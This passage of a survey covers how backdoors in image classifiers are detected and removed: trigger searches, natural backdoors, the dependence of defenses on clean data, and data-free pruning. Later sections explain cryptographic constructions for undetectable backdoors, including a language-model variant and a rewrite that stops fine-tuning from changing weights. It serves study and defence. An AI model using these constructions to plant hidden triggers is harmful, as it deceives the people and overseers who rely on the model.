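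Dong and colleagues propose a different filter for a customer who has already reconstructed a trigger with B3D. The customer stamps the reconstructed trigger on each incoming image and compares the model's scores before and after. The scores change a lot for a clean image but hardly at all for one that already had a trigger. The area under the ROC curve was at least 0.98 on all three datasets. The filter needs only one extra query per input, but it depends on the earlier search having found the backdoor.

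### Scores or only labels

B3D, MNTD and STRIP all use a score for every class, but many services return only the top label. B3D would lose most of its information, because almost none of the random masks at the start of a search would change any label. The masks would all look equally bad, and the customer couldn't tell how to improve them. MNTD would have ten labels instead of 100 scores. STRIP would be less affected, because the defender could still count how often the label changes from one blend to the next.

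A defender who sees only the model's labels can learn only from images close to a border between classes, where a tiny edit is enough to change the label. A provider who hides the scores can therefore make it much harder for customers to detect a backdoor, without denying them access to the model. *AEVA* detects backdoors in this setting, using no scores, weights or training data.

| Method | Output or access needed | Clean images in the original tests | Queries to the suspect model | Extra models trained |
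|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights | The clean training set | Not limited, because the defender has the model | None |
| I-BAU | Weights | As few as 100 | Not limited, because the defender has the model | None |
| B3D | Scores | 10,000 on CIFAR-10, or 1,000 synthetic | 100 loss measurements per step, for every class | None |
| MNTD | Scores | Usually 2% of the size of the training set | 10 | 4,096, and others for validation |
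| STRIP | Scores | A small held-out set | One per blend, for every input | None |

### Triggers that nobody planted

Clean models commonly have weak spots that can mislead a trigger search. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 downloaded models, all trained normally on clean data, for patterns that act like triggers. They found 315, with at least one in every model, and call them natural backdoors.

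In one widely used image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the image caused 93.8% of 50,000 test photographs to be assigned to a single class. A trigger that an attacker had planted in another model for the same task covered 4.6% of the image. The researchers found similar patterns in language models, where adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews reversed one model's classification of 90% of them. They attribute these natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, and partly to architecture and training methods.

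Unlike an ordinary adversarial perturbation, which works on one image, a natural backdoor is a single change that works on most images. Some of the 315 are less powerful than the patch. Tao and colleagues also count changes that affect only one class, and changes that vary from image to image according to a fixed rule.

Their results undermine the comparison at the center of Neural Cleanse. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that Neural Cleanse in effect searches for the smallest adversarial patch, which fools a model whether or not anyone planted a backdoor. The method can distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary adversarial patch only if planted triggers are much smaller than the patches that fool clean models. The 0.9% patch shows that this isn't always true.

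Existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315 natural backdoors, so most clean models may still pass a scan. Better scanners would flag more of them. In the earlier example, an attacker has tampered with ten of 1,000 downloaded models. If every model has a natural backdoor and a scanner finds them all, it flags all 1,000 models, though only 1% of them were tampered with.

Whether the other 990 alarms are false depends on what "backdoored" means. Wang and colleagues define a backdoor as a hidden pattern trained into a network, so a model without a planted pattern is clean and these alarms are false. Tao and colleagues say a model has a backdoor vulnerability if it is accurate on clean inputs but one fixed transformation makes it misclassify most of the chosen images, while a person can still recognize what they show. All 1,000 alarms are correct by this definition.

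The definition of a backdoor also affects which detectors score well. MNTD's training data labels every model without a planted backdoor as clean, so if MNTD works as intended, it should not flag natural backdoors. A trigger search responds to any pattern that works as a trigger, whether or not an attacker planted it. A test that counts alarms on normally trained models as errors therefore favors MNTD, even though an attacker could use some of the patterns that caused those alarms.

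To detect tampering, a defender needs evidence about a pattern's origin, for example whether a model trained on the same data by someone else has the same weakness. The downloader can't check this without the data, but can weaken either kind of backdoor by retraining the model. Tao and colleagues report that retraining models against the patterns they found removed the vulnerabilities they studied and reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

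## How much depends on having clean data?

Nearly every method for examining or repairing a finished model needs clean images, whether to search for a trigger, set a threshold or retrain the weights. Papers call these images auxiliary data, a base set or reserved data, and often describe them only as small and clean. The downloader in the running example has 2,500 unpoisoned images that come from the same collection as the training images but were not used in training. A real defender may have fewer images, and some may be poisoned, unlike the training data or already used to train the model.

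### Five percent of what?

Researchers often give the amount of clean data as a percentage of the training set. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, used 5%, a common choice. The number of samples in that 5% depends on the size of the dataset. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, list the sizes of four datasets, and the last three columns of the table are calculated from those sizes.

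| Dataset | Training images | Classes | 5% of the images | Average per class at 5% | 1,000 images as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 2,500 | 250 | 2.0% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 39,209 | 43 | 1,960 | 46 | 2.6% |
| PubFig (faces) | 12,454 | 83 | 623 | 7.5 | 8.0% |
| ImageNet-1K (varied photographs) | 1,281,167 | 1,000 | about 64,000 | 64 | 0.08% |

The clean set for ImageNet-1K would be larger than the whole CIFAR-10 training set. The number of clean images alone can also mislead, because 1,000 images are 100 per class on CIFAR-10 but only one per class on ImageNet-1K. According to Zeng and colleagues, most existing defenses need fewer than 1,000 clean images, but mainly on datasets with few classes.

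The amount of clean data limits how much of a network the defender can retrain. In *Trap and Replace*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) point out that retraining a whole network from scratch on a few clean images may remove the backdoor but ruins accuracy. Retraining a small part reduces accuracy less but can miss the backdoor, which may be anywhere in the network.

One defense makes the backdoor form in a part of the network that is small enough to replace. The defender trains on the poisoned data with two branches attached to the main part of the network: a small classifier and a branch that reconstructs the original image. Reconstruction forces the main part to preserve ordinary visual detail, so the link between the trigger and the target class forms mostly in the classifier. The defender then discards that classifier and trains a new one on the clean images, leaving the main part unchanged.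 A small clean set is enough because the new classifier has only two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The defender needs both clean images and control of the original training.

### One poisoned image in a hundred

Zeng and colleagues tested four backdoor defenses against BadNets, first with a pure clean set and then with one that contained a few poisoned images. The frequency detector checks an image's frequency spectrum for traces of a trigger. MNTD evaluates a model by its outputs on a few queries. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU retrain the model against a reconstructed or simulated trigger.

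| Defense | Supposedly clean set | Poisoned images in it | Measure | Result with pure set | Result with contaminated set | Chance or no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 100 CIFAR-10 images | 1 | Share of poisoned samples caught | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% |
| MNTD | 1,000 handwritten digits | 10 | Area under the ROC curve | 99.92% | 62.78% | 50% |
| Neural Cleanse | 1,000 traffic signs | 30 | Attack success rate | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% |
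| I-BAU | 1,000 traffic signs | 8 | Attack success rate | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% |

The two removal methods suffer because they train the model to give an image with a trigger its ordinary label, while every poisoned image trains it to associate the trigger with the target class. Zeng and colleagues think I-BAU is more sensitive because it trains on fewer correctly labeled images with a trigger, so a few poisoned images outweigh them more easily.

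The table can't be used to rank the defenses, because the share of poisoned images ranges from 0.8% to 3% and the researchers report only one level of contamination for each. In another test of the frequency detector, the researchers chose its 100 images at random from data with a 5% poisoning rate, so about five should have been poisoned. The detector caught 44.9% of the BadNets samples, far more than it had with a single poisoned image. Contamination did serious harm in both tests, but the 3.11% figure is not a reliable estimate of that harm.

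Random selection is less risky at lower poisoning rates. If 75 of 50,000 images are poisoned, which is still enough for BadNets to work, a random sample of 1,000 would contain 1.5 poisoned images on average and have a 22% chance of containing none. But the defender doesn't know the poisoning rate and can't tell whether a sample is clean.

A defender who collects images independently may not have this problem. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that trusted sources would easily provide the clean data that defenses assume. An attacker who poisoned a public dataset cannot tamper with a company's own photographs. A photograph of a stop sign with a yellow Post-it on it would even help, because its label would be correct. The contamination results matter most for a trainer who must choose the clean set from suspect data.

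Even a fully clean dataset doesn't guarantee that a defender can remove a backdoor. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor around patterns common in ordinary images. When they used clean data to train a new model to imitate the backdoored one, the new model had the backdoor too.

### Checking by eye

Zeng and colleagues tested whether people can pick out clean images. They made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and used a different attack to poison 100 images in each set. Forty-eight experts from data-labeling companies, three per set, looked at each image with its label and decided whether it was clean.

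The experts missed 8.3% of the images when the attacker had changed only the labels. They missed 10.8% of the poisoned samples from ten dirty-label backdoor attacks, and more than 86% of those from five clean-label attacks. They also rejected 9.1% of the clean images.

At these rates, inspecting a set poisoned by a dirty-label attack would leave about 829 images, 11 of them (1.3%) poisoned. This is a higher share than the 0.8% that severely weakened I-BAU. In a set poisoned by a clean-label attack, about 9.5% of the accepted images would be poisoned, compared with 10% before inspection.

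CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels. People might do better with larger photographs, which the researchers didn't test, but these may not help with clean-label attacks whose triggers are too faint to notice.

### Splitting the data against itself

Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, selects clean images automatically. A network trained only on clean images should do badly on poisoned ones, since a stamped frog labeled "airplane" still looks like a frog to it. The defender therefore searches for the split of the data that gives the worst test result:

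$$\max_{B}\sum_{z\notin B} L(\theta_B, z), \qquad \theta_B=\arg\min_\theta \sum_{z\in B} L(\theta,z)$$

Here $z$ is an image with its label, $B$ is the part of the data used for training, $\theta_B$ are the weights learned from $B$, and $L$ is the loss. $B$ must contain at least half of the data and the same number of images from each class. If most images are clean, the worst result should come from putting the poisoned images in the test part.

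Nobody can try every split, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 instead:

1. Train a classifier on all the data for one epoch.
2. During a second epoch, use a small second network to assign each image a weight based on its loss. The classifier learns mainly from images with high weights, while the second network learns to give low weights to images on which the classifier does badly.
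3. Repeat the process to get five such pairs of networks.
4. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur the images, have each pair weigh its own altered version of the dataset, and average the weights.
5. Keep the images with the highest average weights in each class.

In tests of twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, the 1,000 images that Meta-Sift selected never included a poisoned one. The result was the same on traffic signs, faces and three ten-class selections from ImageNet. Using traffic signs selected by Meta-Sift, I-BAU lowered the attack success rate to 10.7%, slightly better than with clean images chosen at random. With images chosen at random from the poisoned data, the rate stayed at 96.6%.

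Methods designed to find poisoned samples did much worse at selecting clean ones. Selecting the CIFAR-10 images with the lowest spectral-signature scores yielded 72% as many poisoned images as random selection for BadNets, and 167% as many for Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack. A method can rank most poisoned images as suspicious and still leave too many among those it ranks least suspicious.

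On traffic signs with one clean-label attack, Meta-Sift was highly precise only when it selected at most about 2,000 images, or 5% of the data. It also needs most of the images in each class to be clean. When a clean-label attack poisoned half of the target class, as in the running example, about 23% of the images selected for that class were poisoned.

The researchers also tested Meta-Sift against adaptive attackers, who knew the method and added noise to the poisoned images so that it would give them high weights. Meta-Sift still selected no poisoned images, but the noise had lowered the success rate of one of the two backdoors from 100% to below 10%. Only the other test, in which BadNets still worked about 90% of the time, gives much evidence of how Meta-Sift performs against such attackers.

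A trainer who has selected clean samples from the training set can also use the defenses for finished models. The downloader can't use Meta-Sift to select clean samples, because Meta-Sift needs the training set.

### Trusting another model instead

A defender can also use a model trained elsewhere in place of clean images. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a publicly available model that matches images with text. CLIP can judge whether the word "airplane" fits a picture without training on the defender's dataset.

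For each image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the defender computes

$$S_i = -\ln p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

twice, once with CLIP's probability for the label and once with that of a network trained on the suspect data for five epochs. A high score from CLIP suggests a wrong label. An unusually low score from the suspect network suggests that it has already learned a trigger, which can expose clean-label attacks as well. The defender keeps images that are outside both the highest 20% of CLIP's scores and the lowest 20% of the suspect network's. In the experiments, this kept about 70% of the data.

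The researchers then gave these filtered images to four defenses that normally need clean data. Two were fine-pruning and I-BAU. The others were mode connectivity repair, which uses clean data to move the weights toward those of a clean model, and adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which removes neurons sensitive to small disturbances. The table shows average attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Defense | Fixed triggers, 5% clean data | Fixed triggers, filtered data | Varying triggers, 5% clean data | Varying triggers, filtered data |
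|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 21.7% | 18.2% | 30.9% | 25.2% |
| Mode connectivity repair | 51.1% | 1.4% | 47.9% | 24.3% |
| I-BAU | 16.5% | 25.7% | 30.3% | 6.2% |
| ANP | 21.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% | 0.6% |

The filtered data did better than the clean data in seven of the eight comparisons, but there was far more of it, about 35,000 images compared with 2,500. The researchers attribute the improvement to the extra data, so the results don't show that a small filtered set would be as good as a small clean one. The exception was I-BAU on fixed triggers, which may reflect its sensitivity to contamination.

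The filter works only if CLIP can recognize what the images show. Xu, Yang and colleagues built a complete defense that uses the filter and also makes the network unlearn the images most likely to be poisoned. They tested it on 17 datasets with three attacks each. It failed outright once, with an attack success rate of 100%, on photographs of house numbers, where CLIP recognized the right digit only 13.4% of the time.

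CLIP could also have a backdoor. When the researchers gave CLIP a backdoor with the same trigger and target class as the poisoned data, their defense still lowered the attack success rate to 0.1%, because the suspect network's scores exposed the trigger. They ran this test only with the simple BadNets trigger. *SemPurify* (2026) describes another method that depends on an outside model. It uses an image-tagging model to disrupt triggers while preserving what the image shows.

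Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a defense in *Mellivora Capensis* that needs neither clean images nor outside models. They found that small perturbations change a backdoored network's answers less for poisoned samples than for clean ones. The defender uses this difference to pick out a few clean samples, then makes the network unlearn them and train again on the rest. The resulting network recognizes poisoned samples but misclassifies clean ones, so the defender trains a new model on the samples it gets wrong. They report an average attack success rate of almost zero across eight attacks. Like Meta-Sift, the method requires the poisoned training set.

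### Images the model hasn't seen

A downloader who collects new photographs avoids the attacker's poison, but the photographs may look different from the training data. Wei and colleagues measured the effect on seven removal methods and seven attacks. They kept the amount the same and changed only the kind of clean image:

- **seen:** clean images from the model's own training set;
- **reserved:** images from the same dataset, kept out of training;
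- **altered:** images with changed brightness;
- **synthetic:** images from a generative model;
- **external:** for CIFAR-10, matching photographs from ImageNet, reduced in size.

Seen images preserved clean accuracy best for every removal method. The researchers selected them with perfect knowledge of which samples were poisoned, so the results show the best a trainer could achieve after filtering the data.

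However, seen images were sometimes worse at removing the backdoor. Fine-tuning on them worked poorly against a blended trigger, and unseen images did better. Wei and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images push the weights further from their backdoored values. A model already fits its training images well, so training on them again tends to change its weights little. Unseen images did not always help, though, and for some attacks they made the results less predictable.

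The cost in accuracy can be high. These are the results for a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy first and attack success rate second:

| Images used for removal | Fine-tuning | ANP |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 88.7% / 1.9% | 89.0% / 1.3% |
| Altered brightness | 88.2% / 1.6% | 86.9% / 0.3% |
| Synthetic | 86.2% / 3.2% | 88.4% / 0.5% |
| External | 76.4% / 1.7% | 82.7% / 0.0% |

With external images, fine-tuning removed the backdoor about as well as with reserved ones but lost another 12 points of accuracy. ANP lost less, probably because pruning changes fewer weights. Plain fine-tuning worked surprisingly well, since Neural Cleanse reported that training on clean images left its BadNets backdoors almost intact. That training lasted only one epoch, which may explain the difference.

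To reduce the loss of accuracy, Wei and colleagues adjust the images before using them. Their method, Guided Input Calibration, makes small changes to each image until the suspect model is more confident of its correct label:

$$\min_{g}\sum_i \ell\bigl(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i\bigr) \quad\text{with}\quad \|g(x_i)-x_i\|\le\delta$$

Here $f$ is the suspect model, $g(x_i)$ is the adjusted image and $\delta$ limits the change. Without this limit, the search could add the trigger to images of the target class, since that would also raise the model's confidence. The researchers report that the adjusted images did not resemble poisoned ones.

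For fine-tuning with external images, the adjustment raised clean accuracy from 76.4% to 85.1%, but it did not always make up for poor data. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, a variant of fine-tuning with synthetic images left a model with 15.4% clean accuracy, and the adjustment raised that only to 39.6%. The attack success rate was below 0.1% in both cases.

### Pruning without any data

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, remove backdoors using the weights alone. Each filter in a network produces one output, called a channel. A trigger is often a small change to the input with a large effect on the answer, so the channels that respond to it should be unusually sensitive. The Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity. For a channel $F_k$, it is the smallest number $C_k$ for which

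$$\|F_k(x)-F_k(x')\| \le C_k\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$. The exact constant is hard to compute, but the weights give an upper limit. For a channel in layer $l$,

$$C_k \le \|w_k\|\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma(W^{(i)})$$

where $w_k$ is the channel's own weights and $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the most that layer $i$ can magnify a change in its input. All channels in a layer share the same product, so the defender only has to compare their own weights. For a convolutional filter, the researchers arrange the weights as a matrix and use its largest singular value, $a_k$.

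The defender removes every channel with

$$a_k > \mu + u\,s$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of these values in the layer, and $u$ is a setting that the defender chooses. If the mean is 1.0, the standard deviation is 0.2 and $u$ is 3, the method removes all channels above 1.6.

To check the idea, Zheng and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor and measured how much adding the trigger changed each channel. Most of the channels that changed far more than the others also had unusually high limits. A defender couldn't repeat this check without the trigger. They report that pruning the channels with unusually high limits weakened several kinds of backdoor with little loss of accuracy, and worked better than the methods they tested that use clean data.

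The method needs white-box access and replaces clean data with an assumption about where backdoors form. An attacker who controls training could add a penalty that keeps every channel's sensitivity within the normal range. A trigger that changes the whole image strongly may not need a very sensitive channel. Wei and colleagues note that data-free methods often have difficulty with other kinds of models or more sophisticated attacks.

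Pruning can also remove channels from a clean network. If the values followed a normal distribution and $u$ were 3, it would remove about seven of 5,000 channels. That may do no harm, but a defender without clean images can't check by measuring the model's accuracy before and after pruning.

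## Can any defender be guaranteed to find a backdoor?

Every defense described so far assumes something about the trigger, the data or the network, and attackers have often succeeded by breaking that assumption. Better defenses can't avoid such assumptions. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who trains the model can plant a backdoor that no feasible computation would detect. But the proofs cover only the task of telling a backdoored model from a clean one. A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor, or judge a single input, even when detection is impossible.

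### A trigger is also a feature

Methods such as spectral signatures treat poisoned samples as outliers. The idea comes from robust statistics, where most of the data follow a distribution with a known shape and an adversary supplies the rest. Nobody has a comparable mathematical description of photographs. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that without such a description, a trigger is just another feature of the data.

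To illustrate this, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels correct. Models trained on these images tended to classify other things with hats as cats. But a dataset that no attacker had touched might also contain many cats in hats. The two datasets could be identical, so no test of the images alone could tell which one came from an attacker. Sometimes the attacker doesn't have to change the data, because a normally trained model already has a natural backdoor. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball."

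The argument relies on examples rather than a formal theorem, but it is hard to refute. A detector that flags the hats and ignores harmless shortcuts needs a rule for telling them apart, and that rule is an assumption. Some defenses assume that clean and poisoned samples have separable representations, and others assume that the trigger is small. Another approach assumes that poisoned samples don't help the model classify clean ones, but a clean-label attack can violate this assumption.

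Certified defenses instead assume that each feature needed for good accuracy appears in more clean training images than the attacker can poison. If this holds, they can guarantee that no attack of that size will succeed. However, many useful features appear in only a few images, so if the model is to stay accurate, these defenses can guarantee safety against only a small number of poisoned samples.

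### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as containing a red square. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on images with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ of its training images have that feature. The output measures how strongly the model favors the image's label. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more such image:

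$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

The assumption is that the trigger, which appears in $p$ training images, is stronger than any other feature that appears in $p$ images, when each feature's strength is measured with a fixed share of its images, such as half, in the training set. An attack succeeds only if the model's output on triggered images is low without poisoning and high with it, so the output must rise steeply at some point as poisoned images are added. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would want to know about it too.

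To measure strength, the researchers trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. From the results, they estimated a weight $w_{z,i}$ for every pair of images, which describes how much training on image $i$ raises the output on image $z$. Poisoned images raise the output on one another. For a group $G$ of images that share a feature, the strength is approximately

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{z\in G}\Bigl(\text{average of } w_{z,i} \text{ over } i\in G \;-\; \text{average of } w_{z,i} \text{ over } i\notin G\Bigr).$$

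If the trigger is stronger than every other feature by a large enough margin, and the weights are accurate enough, the group of $p$ images with the highest value is provably the exact set of poisoned samples. But a defender doesn't know $p$, and finding the highest-value group exactly is too hard. The practical version, which the proof doesn't cover, starts with random groups of several sizes and swaps images in and out as long as the value rises. After 1,000 runs for each size, it discards the images that ended up in the groups most often, usually 10% of the dataset.

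They tested it on eight attacks with poisoning rates from 1.5% to 10%. Without a defense, the networks correctly classified 10.7% to 75.6% of triggered images. After filtering and retraining, the networks classified 83.1% to 85.1% correctly but lost 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points of clean accuracy. An earlier method, which assumes that poisoned samples don't help with clean ones, did slightly better on six of the attacks and kept more clean accuracy on all eight. It did worse on the two clean-label attacks that stamped images without first making them harder to recognize.

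The new assumption failed in one test. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a random half of the dataset contains about 1,250 poisoned images, and the trigger already worked so well that adding one more poisoned image made no difference. Its measured strength was therefore close to zero. Even with the correct set of poisoned images, the area under the ROC curve was only 0.61. It rose to 0.99 when the researchers trained on 30% of the data instead of half, but they could see that something was wrong because they knew which images were poisoned, and a real defender would not know this. A clean dataset also has a strongest feature, so the method as described would discard thousands of good images from it.

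### What "undetectable" means

The downloader and the customer face a different limit, which comes from cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it guarantee approval of any application by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount, and it can sell this service to applicants.

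Let $h$ be a model from an honest training procedure and $\tilde h$ one from the dishonest firm. A detector $A$ examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if every detector that runs in a feasible amount of time satisfies

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\bigr| \le \text{negl}(n).$$

$n$ is a security parameter, which sets, for example, the length of the key. "Feasible" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, and $\text{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. The two probabilities are the detector's true and false positive rates. If they are practically equal for every detector, none does noticeably better than chance.

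The definition has two versions. Black-box undetectability covers detectors with query access, and white-box undetectability covers those with white-box access.

### A trigger that nobody can forge

Goldwasser and colleagues achieve black-box undetectability with digital signatures. Someone signs messages with a secret key and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Producing a valid signature without the secret key would take an infeasible amount of computation.

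The attacker takes any trained model and adds a signature checker that runs beside it. The checker treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model outputs the answer that the attacker encoded in the input. Otherwise, it outputs its ordinary answer.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, each with 256 possible levels. An attacker could store a 512-bit signature in the lowest bit of one sixth of these values. Each value would change by at most one level, so nobody would see the difference.

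The customer can compute the model's answer to any input they can produce. But the original and backdoored models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, which the customer can't produce, so their queries won't reveal the backdoor. A trigger search such as B3D would fail for the same reason. The construction works for every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

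The downloader can also study the weights and might discover the signature checker, which ordinary training would not produce, so the proof doesn't cover white-box access. Even then, they couldn't construct a triggered input, because the network contains only the key for checking signatures. Neural Cleanse therefore couldn't find a trigger, even with access to gradients. But a downloader who located the checker could use it to filter inputs, or remove it from the network.

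Fine-tuning isn't guaranteed to remove a backdoor. The researchers proved that any network can be rewritten with one extra layer so that it gives exactly the same answers but the gradient of every loss function is zero. Gradient descent then never changes the weights. This would look suspicious, but noticing it is a form of detection and doesn't remove the backdoor.

The trigger is also non-replicable, meaning that triggered inputs don't help anyone create new ones. Each contains a signature valid only for its own message, so a defense that tries to imitate the trigger from captured inputs would have no reusable pattern to learn, however many it collected.

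### Backdoors hidden in the weights

For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues need a particular kind of training. In the random Fourier features method, a network has one hidden layer whose weights $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$ are random numbers that never change. Training only adjusts the output weights $w_i$:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i \cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

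The attacker runs this procedure on the correct data but draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution. The weights look like ordinary random numbers, but they are chosen so that adding a secret vector to the input shifts every cosine by about half a period. Since $\cos(a+\pi)=-\cos(a)$, every term changes sign, and so does the model's answer.

To detect this, a defender would have to distinguish the attacker's numbers from truly random ones. The researchers proved that this is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers can't solve these problems efficiently. The researchers also give a similar construction, based on a different hard problem, for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of neuron.

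A bank could demand proof that the firm ran the right program on the right data, and the backdoored model would still pass. To prevent this, the bank would also have to supply the random numbers or have their origin certified. Unlike the signature, this trigger is easy to copy. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and add the difference to any other input.

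*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to any training method, provided that the honest developer obfuscates the network before releasing it. Obfuscation makes a program very hard to understand without changing what it does, and a company might use it to protect trade secrets. The paper relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of equal size always give the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell their obfuscated versions apart.

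A backdoored network does not give the same outputs as a clean one, so this guarantee isn't enough by itself. The attacker also uses a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short secret seed into a string twice as long that looks random. The backdoor opens only if part of the input, after stretching, matches a string stored in the network. The reason nobody can detect it is as follows:

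1. Suppose the stored string were truly random. With a seed of $\lambda$ bits, the generator can produce at most $2^\lambda$ of the $2^{2\lambda}$ possible strings, so the chance that any seed matches is at most $2^{-\lambda}$.
2. The backdoor would then almost certainly never open, and the network would give the same outputs as the clean one. Obfuscation makes these two networks indistinguishable.
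3. The real attacker stores a string that the generator produced from a known seed. Nobody can feasibly tell this string from a random one, so the real backdoored network is indistinguishable from the clean one too.

The attacker also requires a valid signature, which makes the trigger non-replicable. The paper adapts the construction to language models, but this version loses non-replicability and also relies on the assumption that the attacker can hide a code in ordinary text.

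| Construction | Honest training it imitates | Defender's access | Hardness assumption | Can an observer copy the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker | Any | Query access | One-way functions | No |
| Altered random weights | Random Fourier features | White-box | Lattice problems | Yes |
| Obfuscated backdoor | Any, followed by obfuscation | White-box | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation | No |

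### What the proofs leave open

These theorems prove that undetectable backdoors exist if the cryptographic assumptions hold, but they don't show that the attacks people have tested are undetectable. A BadNets patch doesn't use a cryptographic signature, and Neural Cleanse has found many of them. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source must accept the risk of a backdoor. That follows if the source is skilled and determined, but the result doesn't establish how often a scan would catch an ordinary attacker.

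The attacker must also control the training or the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoned data alone would probably not produce a white-box undetectable backdoor, because spectral methods can expose it. A trainer who runs honest code on suspect data therefore still has to tell planted features from natural ones, as in the example of hats and cats, but does not face the cryptographic problem.

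The white-box results do not cover most networks in use. Ordinary training adjusts every layer, and it is an open question whether a backdoor hidden in the initial random weights would survive this training. Kalavasis and colleagues' results apply to ordinarily trained networks only if an honest developer would also have obfuscated them, and they describe their constructions as purely theoretical. A downloader who expects readable weights could refuse an obfuscated network.

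An undetectable backdoor may also be fragile. A little random noise would scramble a signature stored in the lowest bits of an image. Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge this but expect that attackers could modify the trigger to withstand noise. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues presents a provable defense based on noise. The defender averages the model's outputs over many noisy copies of each input, so that two similar inputs can't get very different answers. The model stays accurate if the true answers also change smoothly, but the defense works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input. An attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change.

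### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The noise defense doesn't check whether the model has a backdoor. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) develop this idea and compare it to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Their defender queries the model at random points, most of them far from the input, and works out the answer from the results. Averaging over nearby inputs isn't enough, they point out, because an attacker can corrupt the answers everywhere near an input.

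This requires some known structure in the true answers. Suppose a model predicts a number from $n$ measurements and the true relationship is close to linear. To get a safe answer for an input $x^*$, the defender does the following:

1. Choose a random line through $x^*$ and two points on it, $x$ and $x'$, so that each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the input space.
2. Query the model at both points.
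3. Extend the straight line through the two answers back to $x^*$. If the points lie at distances $r$ and $r'$ from $x^*$, the estimate is

$$y^* = \frac{r'\,f(x)-r\,f(x')}{r'-r}.$$

4. Repeat this many times and take the median.

A model must be accurate on most inputs for people to use it, so most of the random queries return correct answers and the median discards the rest. The attacker may have chosen $x^*$ and corrupted the model's outputs everywhere around it, but the defender's queries rarely land there. The method needs only query access and no labeled data. The number of queries doesn't grow with $n$, whereas learning the linear function from scratch would take a number of samples at least proportional to $n$.

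The method magnifies every error because it divides by the difference between $r$ and $r'$. This difference tends to be small because almost all points in a space with many dimensions lie near the edge. With 100 measurements, the theorem guarantees an answer within 1 unit of the ideal one only if the model is within 0.0005 units of the truth on most inputs. A refined version reduces this magnification but needs some labeled samples and assumes that the noise in the true labels is not malicious. The method also extends to polynomials, where the magnification grows very quickly with the degree.

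Another method produces a whole clean model, for inputs made of $n$ yes-or-no values. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends on whether the number of "yes" values in some subset is odd or even. If the true function uses only parities with large weights, an accurate model must give those parities large weights too, whatever the attacker did. The defender finds them by querying the model, then estimates their weights again from trusted labeled samples, so the attacker has no influence on the result. This works for decision trees whose depth is at most the logarithm of $n$, but only if the suspect model is wrong on at most one input in $n^2$, up to a constant factor. For 1,000 values, that is on the order of one in a million.

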